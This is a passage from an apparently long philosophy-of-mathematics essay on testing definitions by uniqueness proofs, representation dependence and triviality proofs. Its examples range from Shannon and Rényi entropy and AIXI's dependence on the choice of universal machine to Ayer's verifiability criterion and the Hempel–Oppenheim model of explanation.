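*Math That Clicks*, another LessWrong post, recommends proofs like this because they divide a vague disagreement into smaller ones. People can discuss whether each requirement is necessary and correctly stated, instead of arguing about whether the whole formula is right.

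With entropy, the exact statement of the third requirement matters a great deal. Someone might ask only that uncertainty add up for independent choices, such as two unrelated coin tosses. In *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, Duersch and Catanach (2019) describe this additivity as the essential idea behind entropy. But it also admits a family of measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961:

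$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\qquad(\alpha>0,\ \alpha\neq1)$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's entropy. When α is 2, the sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome.

The members of the family can rank two situations differently by how uncertain they are. Suppose one lottery has one outcome with probability 1/2 and eight others with probability 1/16 each, while a second has four equally likely outcomes.

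| Measure | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 | 1.83 bits | 2 bits |

We can also run the first lottery as a coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice among eight. The toss contributes 1 bit and the choice contributes 3 bits half the time, for an average total of 2.5 bits. Only Shannon's measure gives this total. So an author who defends Shannon's formula only by saying that uncertainty adds up for independent events has not ruled out the other measures.

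Another way to fill the gap is to require that entropy be an average. If the surprise of an outcome depends continuously on its probability p alone, and surprises add for independent outcomes, then surprise must be proportional to −log p, and its average is Shannon's entropy. Duersch and Catanach list being an average as the second critical property of entropy.

Even a valid uniqueness proof can't show that its requirements fit the concept being formalized. *Math That Clicks* includes among the obvious requirements that information is never negative. Duersch and Catanach start from other postulates and prove that only one formula satisfies them, and that formula can give negative values. In one of their examples, a model classifies a handwritten 0 that someone has mislabelled as a 3. The model's probabilities start at 10% for every digit and end at 95.2% for 0 and about 0.1% for 3. Kullback–Leibler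 divergence, a standard measure of how far probabilities have moved, is 3.02 bits whichever label people believe. Duersch and Catanach's measure is −7.11 bits if they believe the 3, and 3.25 bits once they correct it to 0. The first number is useful for measuring how much the prediction changed, and the other two for judging whether it improved.

### Links that nobody can use

Readers of Wentworth's post also challenged mutual information itself. One pointed out that it can be high even when no one could use it in practice. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a number in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose someone picks a large random number X, computes hash(X) and hash(X + 1), and then deletes X. The two results have high mutual information, because a person with unlimited time could try every number until one gave the first result, add 1, and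 compute the second. With any real computer, the first result doesn't help predict the second.

Mutual information is an upper limit on what anyone could learn about Y from X with unlimited computing power. Engineers working on secret messages need an upper limit because it errs on the side of caution, but it is much less suitable for estimating what a reader will actually learn from a message. Shannon's argument does single out a measure, but people use "how much X tells us about Y" to mean more than one thing.

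Another reader gave a simpler example of this. If someone is thinking of a number from 1 to 10, learning whether it is odd or even provides 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. But the second fact is much more useful for estimating the number. With no information, the best estimate has an average squared error of 8.25. Knowing whether the number is above 5 reduces this to 2, whereas knowing whether it is odd or even reduces it only to 8.

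### When several definitions pass

Carnap thought that one target could have several good replacements. When a reader objected on these grounds to requiring exactly one, Wentworth answered that reasons can legitimately support a whole set of answers, just as x² + y² + z² = 1 defines a whole sphere. The mistake is to want a circle, have reasons that establish only the sphere, and then pick one of the circles on it as if the reasons singled it out.

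A definition can also have a better argument than the one its author gives. One reader suggested that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is ad hoc because the average distance without squaring would measure spread just as well. Others replied that variance has a special role in sums. For example, suppose one game pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another pays 0 half the time and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average distance is 1 in both games, but the variances are 1 and 2. After 100 rounds, the total winnings have a standard deviation of 10 in the first game and about 14 in the second. Variance predicts this difference, but average distance does not. So a reader who judged variance only as a measure of spread would have raised a false alarm.

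### Definitions that theorems justify

Most of the reasons so far have been intuitions about what a concept should be like. Mathematicians often have reasons of other kinds. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, studied the definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of systems that change by a fixed rule. She distinguishes four common ways of justifying a definition:

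- People need it to prove a valuable theorem. The functions x, x², x³, … are continuous between 0 and 1, but their limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the end. To prove that limits of continuous functions are continuous, mathematicians needed a stricter definition of convergence, called uniform convergence.
- It captures a valuable idea about the natural world. For example, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures the highest average amount of information that a system can produce per step.
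- It is equivalent to a condition that people already care about. The formula R = 1/limsup |aₖ|^(1/k) looks arbitrary, but for a power series Σ aₖxᵏ it gives the number R such that the series converges when |x| < R and diverges when |x| > R.
- It removes a redundant part of an accepted definition. In measure theory, for example, people can drop a clause about intersections of sets because it follows from the clauses about complements and unions.

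The philosopher Imre Lakatos had already described the first kind. One of his examples was Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set. Suppose that we want to assign a length to complicated sets of points on a line. We can cover a set A with a sequence of intervals and add up their lengths. The outer measure μ*(A) is the greatest lower bound of the totals that we can get in this way. But outer measure has a defect, because some sets with no points in common have outer measures that add up to more than the outer measure of their union. Carathéodory avoided the problem by calling a set E measurable only if

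$$\mu^*(A)=\mu^*(A\cap E)+\mu^*(A\setminus E)\quad\text{for every set }A$$

E must cut every set A into two parts whose outer measures add up to the outer measure of A. Nobody would guess this condition by thinking about length, and testing E against every set, however strange, seems odd. The mathematician Paul Halmos, whom Werndl quotes, justified it by its "absolute complete success as a tool of proving the extension theorem". This theorem lets people extend the sizes of simple sets, such as intervals, consistently to a far larger collection.

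The proof also shows why A has to be arbitrary. To prove that the union of two measurable sets E and F is measurable, we cut A with E and then cut the remainder, A∖E, with F. The remainder can be a very strange set, so the second step works only if F cuts strange sets correctly.

A theorem, like an intuition, can fit a rival definition equally well. The extension theorem also holds for a smaller collection than Carathéodory's, the sets built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and unions of sequences. But Carathéodory's is the largest collection of this kind on which outer measure adds up correctly, and that property does single it out.

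A definition can have more than one of Werndl's justifications. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai wanted their entropy to measure randomness, but also to show that some systems older methods can't tell apart are different. Equivalent systems have equal entropy. Endless tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 1 bit per step and endless throws of a fair three-sided die have about 1.585, so the two systems can't be equivalent.

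It is also easy to defend a good definition with the wrong reason. A Bernoulli system is one that is equivalent to endless throws of a die. The mathematician Donald Ornstein gave another definition of the same systems, which requires a way of dividing the possible states into cells such that

1. the cells that the system occupies at different times are independent, and
2. the whole sequence of cells, past and future, determines the state.

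Three philosophers argued in 2006 that Ornstein's definition of a Bernoulli system captures randomness because its first condition requires independence. They did not discuss the second condition. In Werndl's counterexample, a point moves in a cube, and each step scrambles its x and y coordinates but leaves z unchanged. Whether x is below 1/2 behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, so the first condition holds, but the system is not a Bernoulli system because z is fixed. The philosophers' argument would therefore have supported a definition without the second condition just as well, even though the cube would satisfy that definition and does not satisfy Ornstein's. A better justification for Ornstein's definition is its equivalence to throwing a die.

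Werndl found that authors often only hint at their reasons for a definition, and that several standard books give no justification for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Readers then have to reconstruct the argument before they can test it, and if it fails, they may only have reconstructed the wrong argument.

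## Changing the arbitrary choices of representation

Authors often leave out their reasons for a definition, but a reader can check for representation dependence without knowing them. Every exact definition needs some choices that the target concept does not dictate, such as a unit, a code or a list of basic terms. The check has three steps:

1. List these choices.
2. Change one of them, leave the others alone, and apply the definition to the same cases again.
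3. Record whether only the numbers changed, or also the verdicts that people want from the definition.

Temperature is an easy example. If it was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, an American would give the temperatures as 50 °F and 68 °F. The numbers differ, but today is warmer on both scales. Today is "twice as warm" only in Celsius, however. So both scales are good for comparing temperatures, but neither supports statements about ratios. (For those, physicists use the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary.)

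### Counting errors about the weather

Scientists often replace a false theory with another false theory that seems closer to the truth. Philosophers have tried to define this closeness. When Karl Popper's definition was shown to fail in 1974, Pavel Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors instead.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still. A has one error and B has three, so A is closer to the truth.

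The philosopher David Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness explains his objection with two invented words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so hot, rainy weather is Minnesotan and so is cold, dry weather. It is "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. People who use these words in place of "rainy" and "windy" can still describe all eight kinds of weather, but they count different errors:

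| | Ordinary vocabulary | Errors | New vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Now B is closer to the truth than A. This changes the verdict, since the whole purpose of the definition was to determine which theory is closer.

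Logic alone gives no reason to prefer our words to the new ones. The new words' definitions look more complicated only because they are written in our vocabulary. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan".

One reply is that some vocabularies are privileged because their words stand for real properties. On this view, "rainy" stands for a real property and "Minnesotan" does not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we would learn from a developed science which properties are real.

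This reply requires people to know the privileged vocabulary before they can judge how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two differ only about the rain. In the new vocabulary this doesn't follow, because if the truth is hot, rainy and windy, the first description has three errors and the second has two. Defenders of the reply can say that evidence might also help us find the genuine properties, for instance by showing which ones enter into causal relations. That is reasonable, but it makes measuring closeness depend on a second, harder inquiry.

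The reply also does little when both vocabularies use ordinary properties, such as time and speed, rather than artificial ones. Say a car drove 100 km in 2 hours, averaging 50 km/h. One witness reports 200 km in 4 hours, and another reports 200 km in 2 hours. If we count errors about distance and time, the first witness made two and the second made one. If we count errors about distance and speed, the first made one, because 200 km in 4 hours is also 50 km/h, and the second made two.

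Tichý answered Miller differently, by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary vocabulary, the truth and theory A are neighbours that differ in one respect, but their supposed translations differ in all three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are next to it, the translations must be wrong, and there is no contradiction.

A serious drawback of Tichý's answer is that two groups of forecasters could observe the same rain, reason equally well and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be near the truth and the other far from it. According to the encyclopedia, physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum. Most people would regard these as two versions of one theory, but Tichý's answer implies that they may not be.

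### Green and grue

Philosophers had already been through much the same dispute about induction. In the 1940s Carnap and Hempel looked for formal rules that determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Nelson Goodman objected in 1946 that such rules give conflicting predictions when the vocabulary changes, and he later made the point with the word "grue".

A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. A rule that depends only on the form of the sentences must give "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" the same support. But the first implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

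Carnap replied in 1947 that inductive logic should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose meaning does not involve any particular object, place or time. "Green" qualifies, but "grue" does not, since its definition includes the year 2030.

Goodman answered that this depends on where people start. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", applying to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. A person who starts with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" is the word that mentions a date. The same symmetry can be used to defend "Minnesotan". Carnap's appeal to qualitative predicates is the same kind of reply as Armstrong's appeal to genuine properties.

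Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have often used it in successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" in that way. This distinguishes the two words, but it gives up the idea that the form of the sentences is enough. In 1964 Hempel accepted that a purely formal criterion can't pick out the right terms. So a change of vocabulary exposed a problem with the kind of definition he and Carnap had been looking for, and adjusting one of the formulas could not have fixed it.

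### A dependence with a limit

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an arbitrary choice makes only a limited difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the tosses have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

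The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The definition therefore has to name a universal machine, which is one that can imitate any other machine if it gets the right program:

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

Here U is the machine, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Nothing in the idea of complexity tells us which universal machine to use. However, for any two of them, U and V, the invariance theorem says that there is a constant c such that

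$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every string }x$$

To prove this, we write a translator that lets U run programs meant for V. Putting it in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. The extra length is the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction.

If two machines' complexity values for any string differ by at most c = 5,000 bits, the machines can rank two strings differently only when the strings' complexities are within 10,000 bits of each other on each machine. That rarely matters for strings of many millions of bits, but for a string of 20 bits, c can be much larger than anything we want to measure. We could build a universal machine that prints the whole of *War and Peace* when its program is the single digit 1, and otherwise drops the first digit and runs the rest as usual. On this machine, *War and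 Peace* would have a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of any other text would go up by at most one bit.

The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine affects a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff based on the same idea. His method considers every computable explanation of the data so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If a computable rule generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is.

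### AIXI and the choice of machine

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His formal model of an ideal learning agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computable environment it might be in, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, so one might hope for a similar invariance theorem.

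Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that there can't be one. They proved that for almost any behaviour, however foolish, some universal machine makes AIXI stick to it. Their construction works as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. It could be "always do nothing".
2. Describe an environment ν that behaves like AIXI's original mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
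3. Pick a small number ε and give AIXI the new mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still gives some weight to every computable environment, as AIXI's definition requires. If ε is 0.001, the agent starts out about 99.9% sure that disobeying π leads to hell. It can't learn otherwise by obeying, because ν and ξ make identical predictions for an obedient agent. Disobeying has an expected reward of less than ε, so AIXI will follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

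Consider a task where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit, 0 or 1, that it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, AIXI can be stuck with an average reward of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would avoid this, because the prospect of later punishment can't affect its choices.

The result also undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with the same kind of weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one if the machines differ. If the test uses a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

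Another argument that AIXI is ideal doesn't depend on the weights. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival at some point acts differently from a given policy, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then rewards the given policy's action forever and punishes any other action forever. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish good agents from bad ones, and the measure that can depends on the choice of machine.

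Researchers have found partial remedies. The dogmatic agent fails because it never tries anything new. Tor Lattimore had already described an agent in 2013 that adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. Its expected reward, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whichever machine supplies the weights. In 2016 Leike, Hutter and two colleagues proved a similar guarantee for an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again.

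These guarantees concern only the long run, so early behaviour can still depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent can satisfy such a criterion by entering a trap it can never leave, because the best reward achievable there is low and easy to get. Lattimore's agent even has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The other remedy would be to find a natural universal machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily different machines can simulate one another, but he found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

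### Which variables belong in a causal model

People who define causation mathematically must choose which variables to include. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition under which, roughly, one event caused another if changing the first would have changed the second, with certain other variables held fixed. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) examines how much the definition's results depend on the choice of variables.

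In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A simple model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle:

$$\text{bottle breaks}=\text{Suzy throws}\ \lor\ \text{Billy throws}$$

(The sign ∨ means "or".) Suzy and Billy play identical roles in this equation, so the definition makes both throws causes. Halpern then adds variables for whether each rock hits an intact bottle, with Billy's rock hitting only if Suzy's does not. The definition then makes only Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's rock did not in fact hit an intact bottle, and if we hold that fixed, it makes no difference whether he threw.

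The verdict has changed, but the choice of model was not arbitrary, because the simple model leaves out the part of the story where Suzy's rock arrives first. A check for representation dependence should change only how the model expresses the facts.

An example from the philosopher Ned Hall, which Halpern tells as a story about an opinion poll, is closer to Miller's. Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, and David asks Edward. Betty and Edward both prefer the Democrats, and an official records what Alice and David report. David's report clearly isn't a cause of the record of Betty's preference. But if we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree, that record follows from David's report together with the agreement. The definition then makes David's report a cause of the record, a result Hall called "plainly silly".

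Halpern disagrees. In his second version of the story, nobody talks to Betty. Xavier asks Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference. The official works out Betty's preference from that and David's report, so it is perfectly reasonable to say that David's report helped to cause Betty's record. Halpern thinks the two sets of variables describe two different arrangements, much as Tichý thought the two weather vocabularies describe different possibilities.

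Halpern has a better basis for this than Tichý had. Anyone who adds a variable to a causal model commits to the claim that someone could intervene on it separately. We can therefore ask whether Betty's record would change if David changed his report. If it would not, the first set of variables is right, and if it would, the second is. We have no comparable test for deciding whether to count errors in rain or in Minnesotan weather.

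Halpern also found a more troubling problem, which is that adding variables to a model can change its verdict about what caused what. Suppose that A and B both happen but have nothing to do with each other. We add a variable X that normally equals 1, and let B fail only if X is 0 and A does not happen. The relations between the old variables stay the same, but A now counts as a cause of B, because A would matter if X were 0. Adding another variable can reverse this verdict, and Halpern proved that the verdict can keep alternating forever as more variables are added.

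To prevent this, he counts only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their usual values, adding them can never turn a single event that was not a cause into a cause. Halpern admits that this is a strong assumption, but argues that what people leave out of a causal story usually behaves as expected, which is often why nobody mentioned it. That is plausible for rocks and bottles, but less reassuring for a process that nobody understands yet, where people can't say what is normal.

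### Entropy in metres and centimetres

Standard definitions can fail the check too. For a continuous quantity X with probability density f, the counterpart of Shannon's entropy is the differential entropy

$$h(X)=-\int f(x)\log_2 f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose an insect has landed on a metre stick, with every position equally likely. In metres, the density is 1 between 0 and 1, so the differential entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In centimetres, the density is 1/100 between 0 and 100, so the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, even though only the unit has changed. On a stick half a metre long, the entropy in metres would be −1 bit.

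Differential entropy therefore can't be an absolute amount of uncertainty. A change of unit adds the same number to every entropy, so it doesn't affect comparisons between sticks. But other changes of variable can reverse comparisons. For example, one factory cuts square tiles with sides between 1 and 2 metres, and another cuts them with sides between 3 and 3.5 metres, with all lengths in each range equally likely. The side length is more uncertain at the first factory, where its entropy is 0 bits, compared with −1 at the second. But the area in square metres is more uncertain at the second factory, where its entropy is 1.70 bits, compared with 1.56 at the first. Areas at the second factory range from 9 to 12.25, a slightly wider interval than the first factory's 1 to 4.

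Shannon pointed out this dependence in 1948 and explained why it did little harm. The quantities he needed for communication are differences between two entropies, and a change of variable shifts both by the same amount. If someone tells us which half of the metre stick the insect is on, the differential entropy of its position falls from 0 to −1 bit in metres and from 6.64 to 5.64 bits in centimetres, so the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

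Engineers still use differential entropy in this way. Rejecting the formula in 1948 because its value depends on the choice of units would have been a mistake, but that dependence is a good warning against using it to decide which of two quantities is more uncertain in an absolute sense.

### Strange notations for numbers

Turing's definition of computability also depends on an easily overlooked choice of notation. Turing machines work on strings of symbols, and a string represents a number only under some notation. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives the example of a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks instead use n + 1 strokes for n, so that 0 is written as one stroke. Under that convention, the same machine computes 2n + 1.

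This difference is harmless because the same functions are computable under both conventions, although different machines compute them. Changing the alphabet is harmless too. *Relatively Acceptable Notation* (2022) explains that a computable rule can match the natural numbers with any infinite set of strings whose members a machine can recognize.

But other notations change which functions are computable. Let S be the set of code numbers of sentences that are provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. If the system is consistent, no Turing machine that uses ordinary notation can decide whether a number is in S. Let rows with an even number of strokes stand for the members of S, in increasing order, and let rows with an odd number stand for the other numbers. A machine can now decide whether a number is in S by checking whether its row has an even number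 of strokes.

The same trick works for any infinite set of numbers that leaves out infinitely many others. *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes related tricks that let Turing machines solve the halting problem, which is to tell which programs eventually stop.

Someone who applied the check mechanically in 1936 might have rejected one of the most successful definitions in mathematics. Requiring a function to be computable in every notation would not have helped. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proved in 1982 that a function passes this test only if, apart from finitely many inputs, it always gives the same value or always returns the input unchanged. Even adding 1 would not count as computable.

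The strange notation is a bad choice because a person has to know which sentences are unprovable to find out which number a row of seven strokes stands for. This moves the hard part of the problem from the calculation into the notation.

Rescorla objects to the seemingly natural requirement that the notation itself be computable. He considers it circular, because it uses the concept of a computable notation to explain what a computable function is. He accepts that Church's thesis is true, but denies that Turing's work analyses the ordinary concept of a computable function on numbers. In his view, Turing's limits apply to what a person does with symbols, not to what the symbols mean.

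One way to avoid the circle is to require that people be able to count in the notation, meaning that they can write the next numeral after any given one by following rules. They can then translate any numeral into ordinary notation by counting up from the numeral for 0 until they reach it, so exactly the usual functions are computable. The requirement concerns only rules for changing strings, which Turing analysed without relying on any notation for numbers. It does single out counting, but a notation in which nobody can count is of little use for arithmetic.

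### When dependence is a real warning

These false alarms show that a definition's results can depend on representation without the definition being premature. The dependence is a warning sign if people have no independent reason to prefer one representation, and if switching between representations changes verdicts they need in cases that matter to them.

Turing computability passes this test because people have a reason to prefer notations in which they can count. Shannon's use of differential entropy passes because he needed only differences between entropies. Kolmogorov complexity passes for long strings, but claims about the complexity of very short strings are suspect. Counting a theory's errors fails the test, at least for theories that people can state in several equally ordinary vocabularies.

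For AIXI, the solution that works for number notations would mean allowing only machines that are easy to translate into one another. This would exclude the bad machines only if the limit on translator length were extremely strict, and someone would still have to choose the machine from which to measure. Leike and Hutter considered this solution and calculated how long the translators would have to be. With ε = 0.001, ordinary programs need at most 10 extra bits to run on the machine that makes AIXI dogmatic. The translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing".

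The narrower sign depends on judging which options are arbitrary, so a defender can always answer that the critic's alternative is unnatural. That answer is harder to defend when the critic compares two representations that people already use. The "Minnesotan" example shows that a problem is possible in principle, but the example of distance and speed is much harder to dismiss.

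## Looking for a proof that the definition is trivial

A definition can give the same answer in every vocabulary and still be useless, because the answer is always yes. If every scientific law explained every fact, saying that a law explains a fact would convey no information. Critics have proved that several respected definitions are trivial in this way, or nearly so, and most of the proofs use only elementary logic.

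Their main tool is the rule logicians call addition, by which any statement p entails "p or q", whatever q is. If Paris is in France, then it is also true that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. The rule is sound, since an "or" statement is true if either half is, but it lets people attach irrelevant material to any truth. Conjunctions allow something similar, because "p and q" entails p whatever q is.

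A reader can use these rules to test a new definition:

1. Find a place where the definition requires only that some premise exists, without limiting much what the premise may be.
2. Choose a case that the definition ought to reject, ideally one whose parts have nothing to do with each other.
3. Fill the open place with compounds of those parts and of unrelated sentences, using "and", "or", "not" and "if".
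4. If the definition accepts the case, check whether the construction relied on anything peculiar to it. If it didn't, the same construction will work for other cases too.

### "The Absolute is lazy"

The philosopher A. J. Ayer wanted to show that much of traditional metaphysics is meaningless. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he argued that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation is relevant to whether it is true. Claims about "the Absolute", which some philosophers had placed beyond all experience, were supposed to fail this test. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) use the example "The Absolute is lazy".

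Ayer could not require that a meaningful statement be provable by observation, because no finite number of observations entails that arsenic is always poisonous. He therefore set a weaker requirement in his first definition, under which a statement S is meaningful if S and some other premises together entail an observation sentence that those premises do not entail alone.

He put no limit on the other premises. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that one of them could be "If the Absolute is lazy, this is red." This premise alone doesn't entail that this is red, but together with "The Absolute is lazy" it does. The statement about the Absolute therefore counts as meaningful. So does any other statement S, because we can always add the premise "If S, this is red."

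Ayer's second edition, in 1946, had a stricter definition with two levels:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if it and some observation sentences together entail another one that those sentences do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if it and some other premises together entail an observation sentence that the premises do not entail alone. Each premise must be directly verifiable, true by virtue of its meaning, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

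A statement is now meaningful if it is verifiable in either way. This keeps out Berlin's premise unless someone can verify it independently.

Hempel attacked the new version with the conjunction "This is red and the Absolute is lazy." It entails "This is red", so it is directly verifiable. Hempel assumed that meaningful sentences are the ones that are true or false, and that a sentence is true exactly when its negation is false. If the conjunction is true, it is true that the Absolute is lazy. If the conjunction is false but this is red, it is false that the Absolute is lazy. Either way, "the Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and therefore meaningful.

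Ayer could have escaped by rejecting one of Hempel's assumptions. Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, gave an argument that needs neither of them. It starts with three observation sentences, none of which entails another. Let p be "the kettle is hot", q "the cup is blue" and r "the window is open", and let s be "the Absolute is lazy". Now combine them:

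$$(\neg p\land q)\lor(r\land\neg s)$$

In words, either the kettle is not hot and the cup is blue, or the window is open and the Absolute is not lazy. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Add p to the compound. A hot kettle rules out the first half, so the second half must be true and the window is open. The sentence p alone does not entail this, so the compound is directly verifiable.
2. The compound can therefore serve as a premise for testing s. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half is false, so the first half must be true and the cup is blue.
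3. The compound alone does not entail that the cup is blue, since the cup could be red if the window is open and the Absolute is hard-working. So s is indirectly verifiable.

Step 3 fails only if the compound entails q by itself. In that case, r and ¬s must together entail q, which makes ¬s directly verifiable because r alone does not entail q. So for every sentence, either it or its negation passes Ayer's test. The exception doesn't help Ayer, because anyone who considers "The Absolute is lazy" nonsense must think the same of "The Absolute is not lazy".

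Ayer offered his definition as a way to decide which sentences are meaningful. A defender might dismiss Church's compound as artificial, since nobody would use it in a real inquiry, but then readers would have to sort out the artificial sentences themselves before applying the definition.

### Why metals explain seawater

In 1948 Hempel and the chemist and philosopher Paul Oppenheim defined scientific explanation. They thought scientists explain a fact by deriving it from a general law and some particular circumstances. "All metals conduct electricity" and "this wire is metal" together explain why this wire conducts. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon lists their informal requirements in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. The argument must be valid and need a general law, and its premises must be true and have empirical content.

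Hempel and Oppenheim then wrote an exact definition for a simple formal language, using two technical terms. A singular sentence is about named things and contains no "all" or "some". A basic sentence is a singular sentence that only ascribes or denies one property or relation, such as "this wire is not metal".

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, showed that their definition comes down to four conditions. T and C explain a singular sentence E if and only if

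1. T is a theory, which here means, roughly, a true general sentence,
2. C is singular and true,
3. T and C together entail E, and
4. some set K of basic sentences entails C, but entails neither E nor the negation of T.

Hempel and Oppenheim included the fourth condition because they had tried to trivialize their own definition before publishing it. In their example (with electricity in place of heat), T is "All metals conduct electricity" and E is "Mount Everest is snowcapped". T entails "If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts electricity." C is "If the Eiffel Tower is no exception to the law about metals, Mount Everest is snowcapped." In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its second part is, so C is true. T and C together entail E, but C alone does not. Without the fourth condition, the definition would therefore count T and C as an explanation of E.

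Condition 4 blocks this. To establish C without first establishing that there is snow on Everest, someone would have to find that the Eiffel Tower is metal and doesn't conduct, which would refute the law. So no suitable K exists.

Kaplan found a way around the condition. Suppose someone tries to explain why seawater conducts electricity by citing the law about metals and the premise "seawater is a metal". The premise is false, since seawater conducts because of the salt dissolved in it. But Kaplan's device replaces a false premise C with "C or E". Here this gives "seawater is a metal or seawater conducts electricity", which meets all four conditions:

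1. "All metals conduct electricity" is general and true.
2. The new premise is singular, and it is true because its second half is.
3. The law and the premise together entail that seawater conducts. If the first half of the premise holds, the law gives the result, and the second half already is the result.
4. Let K contain only "seawater is a metal". By addition, K entails the new premise. It does not entail that seawater conducts, or that the law is false.

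The same trick lets the law explain why a lemon, or any other conductor, conducts. Kaplan traced the problem to condition 4, which requires only that K could have been true. In his view, the premise must be verifiable from basic sentences that are actually true, and "seawater is a metal" is false.

### Five theorems and two repairs

In the same issue of the journal, Rolf Eberle, Kaplan and Richard Montague proved five theorems against the 1948 definition. According to their abstract on PhilArchive, the theorems show roughly that, under that definition, almost any theory can explain almost any singular sentence. Salmon works through one of their constructions, which applies even when the theory and the fact share no predicates.

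Applied to Mount Everest, the proof first weakens the law "All metals conduct electricity" to a new theory T′, "All metals conduct electricity or all mountains are snowcapped," which follows from the law by addition. T′ is general, and it is true because its first half is. The new premise C is "If the Eiffel Tower is no exception to the law about metals, or if Mount Everest is not a mountain, then Mount Everest is snowcapped." C is true because Everest is snowcapped.

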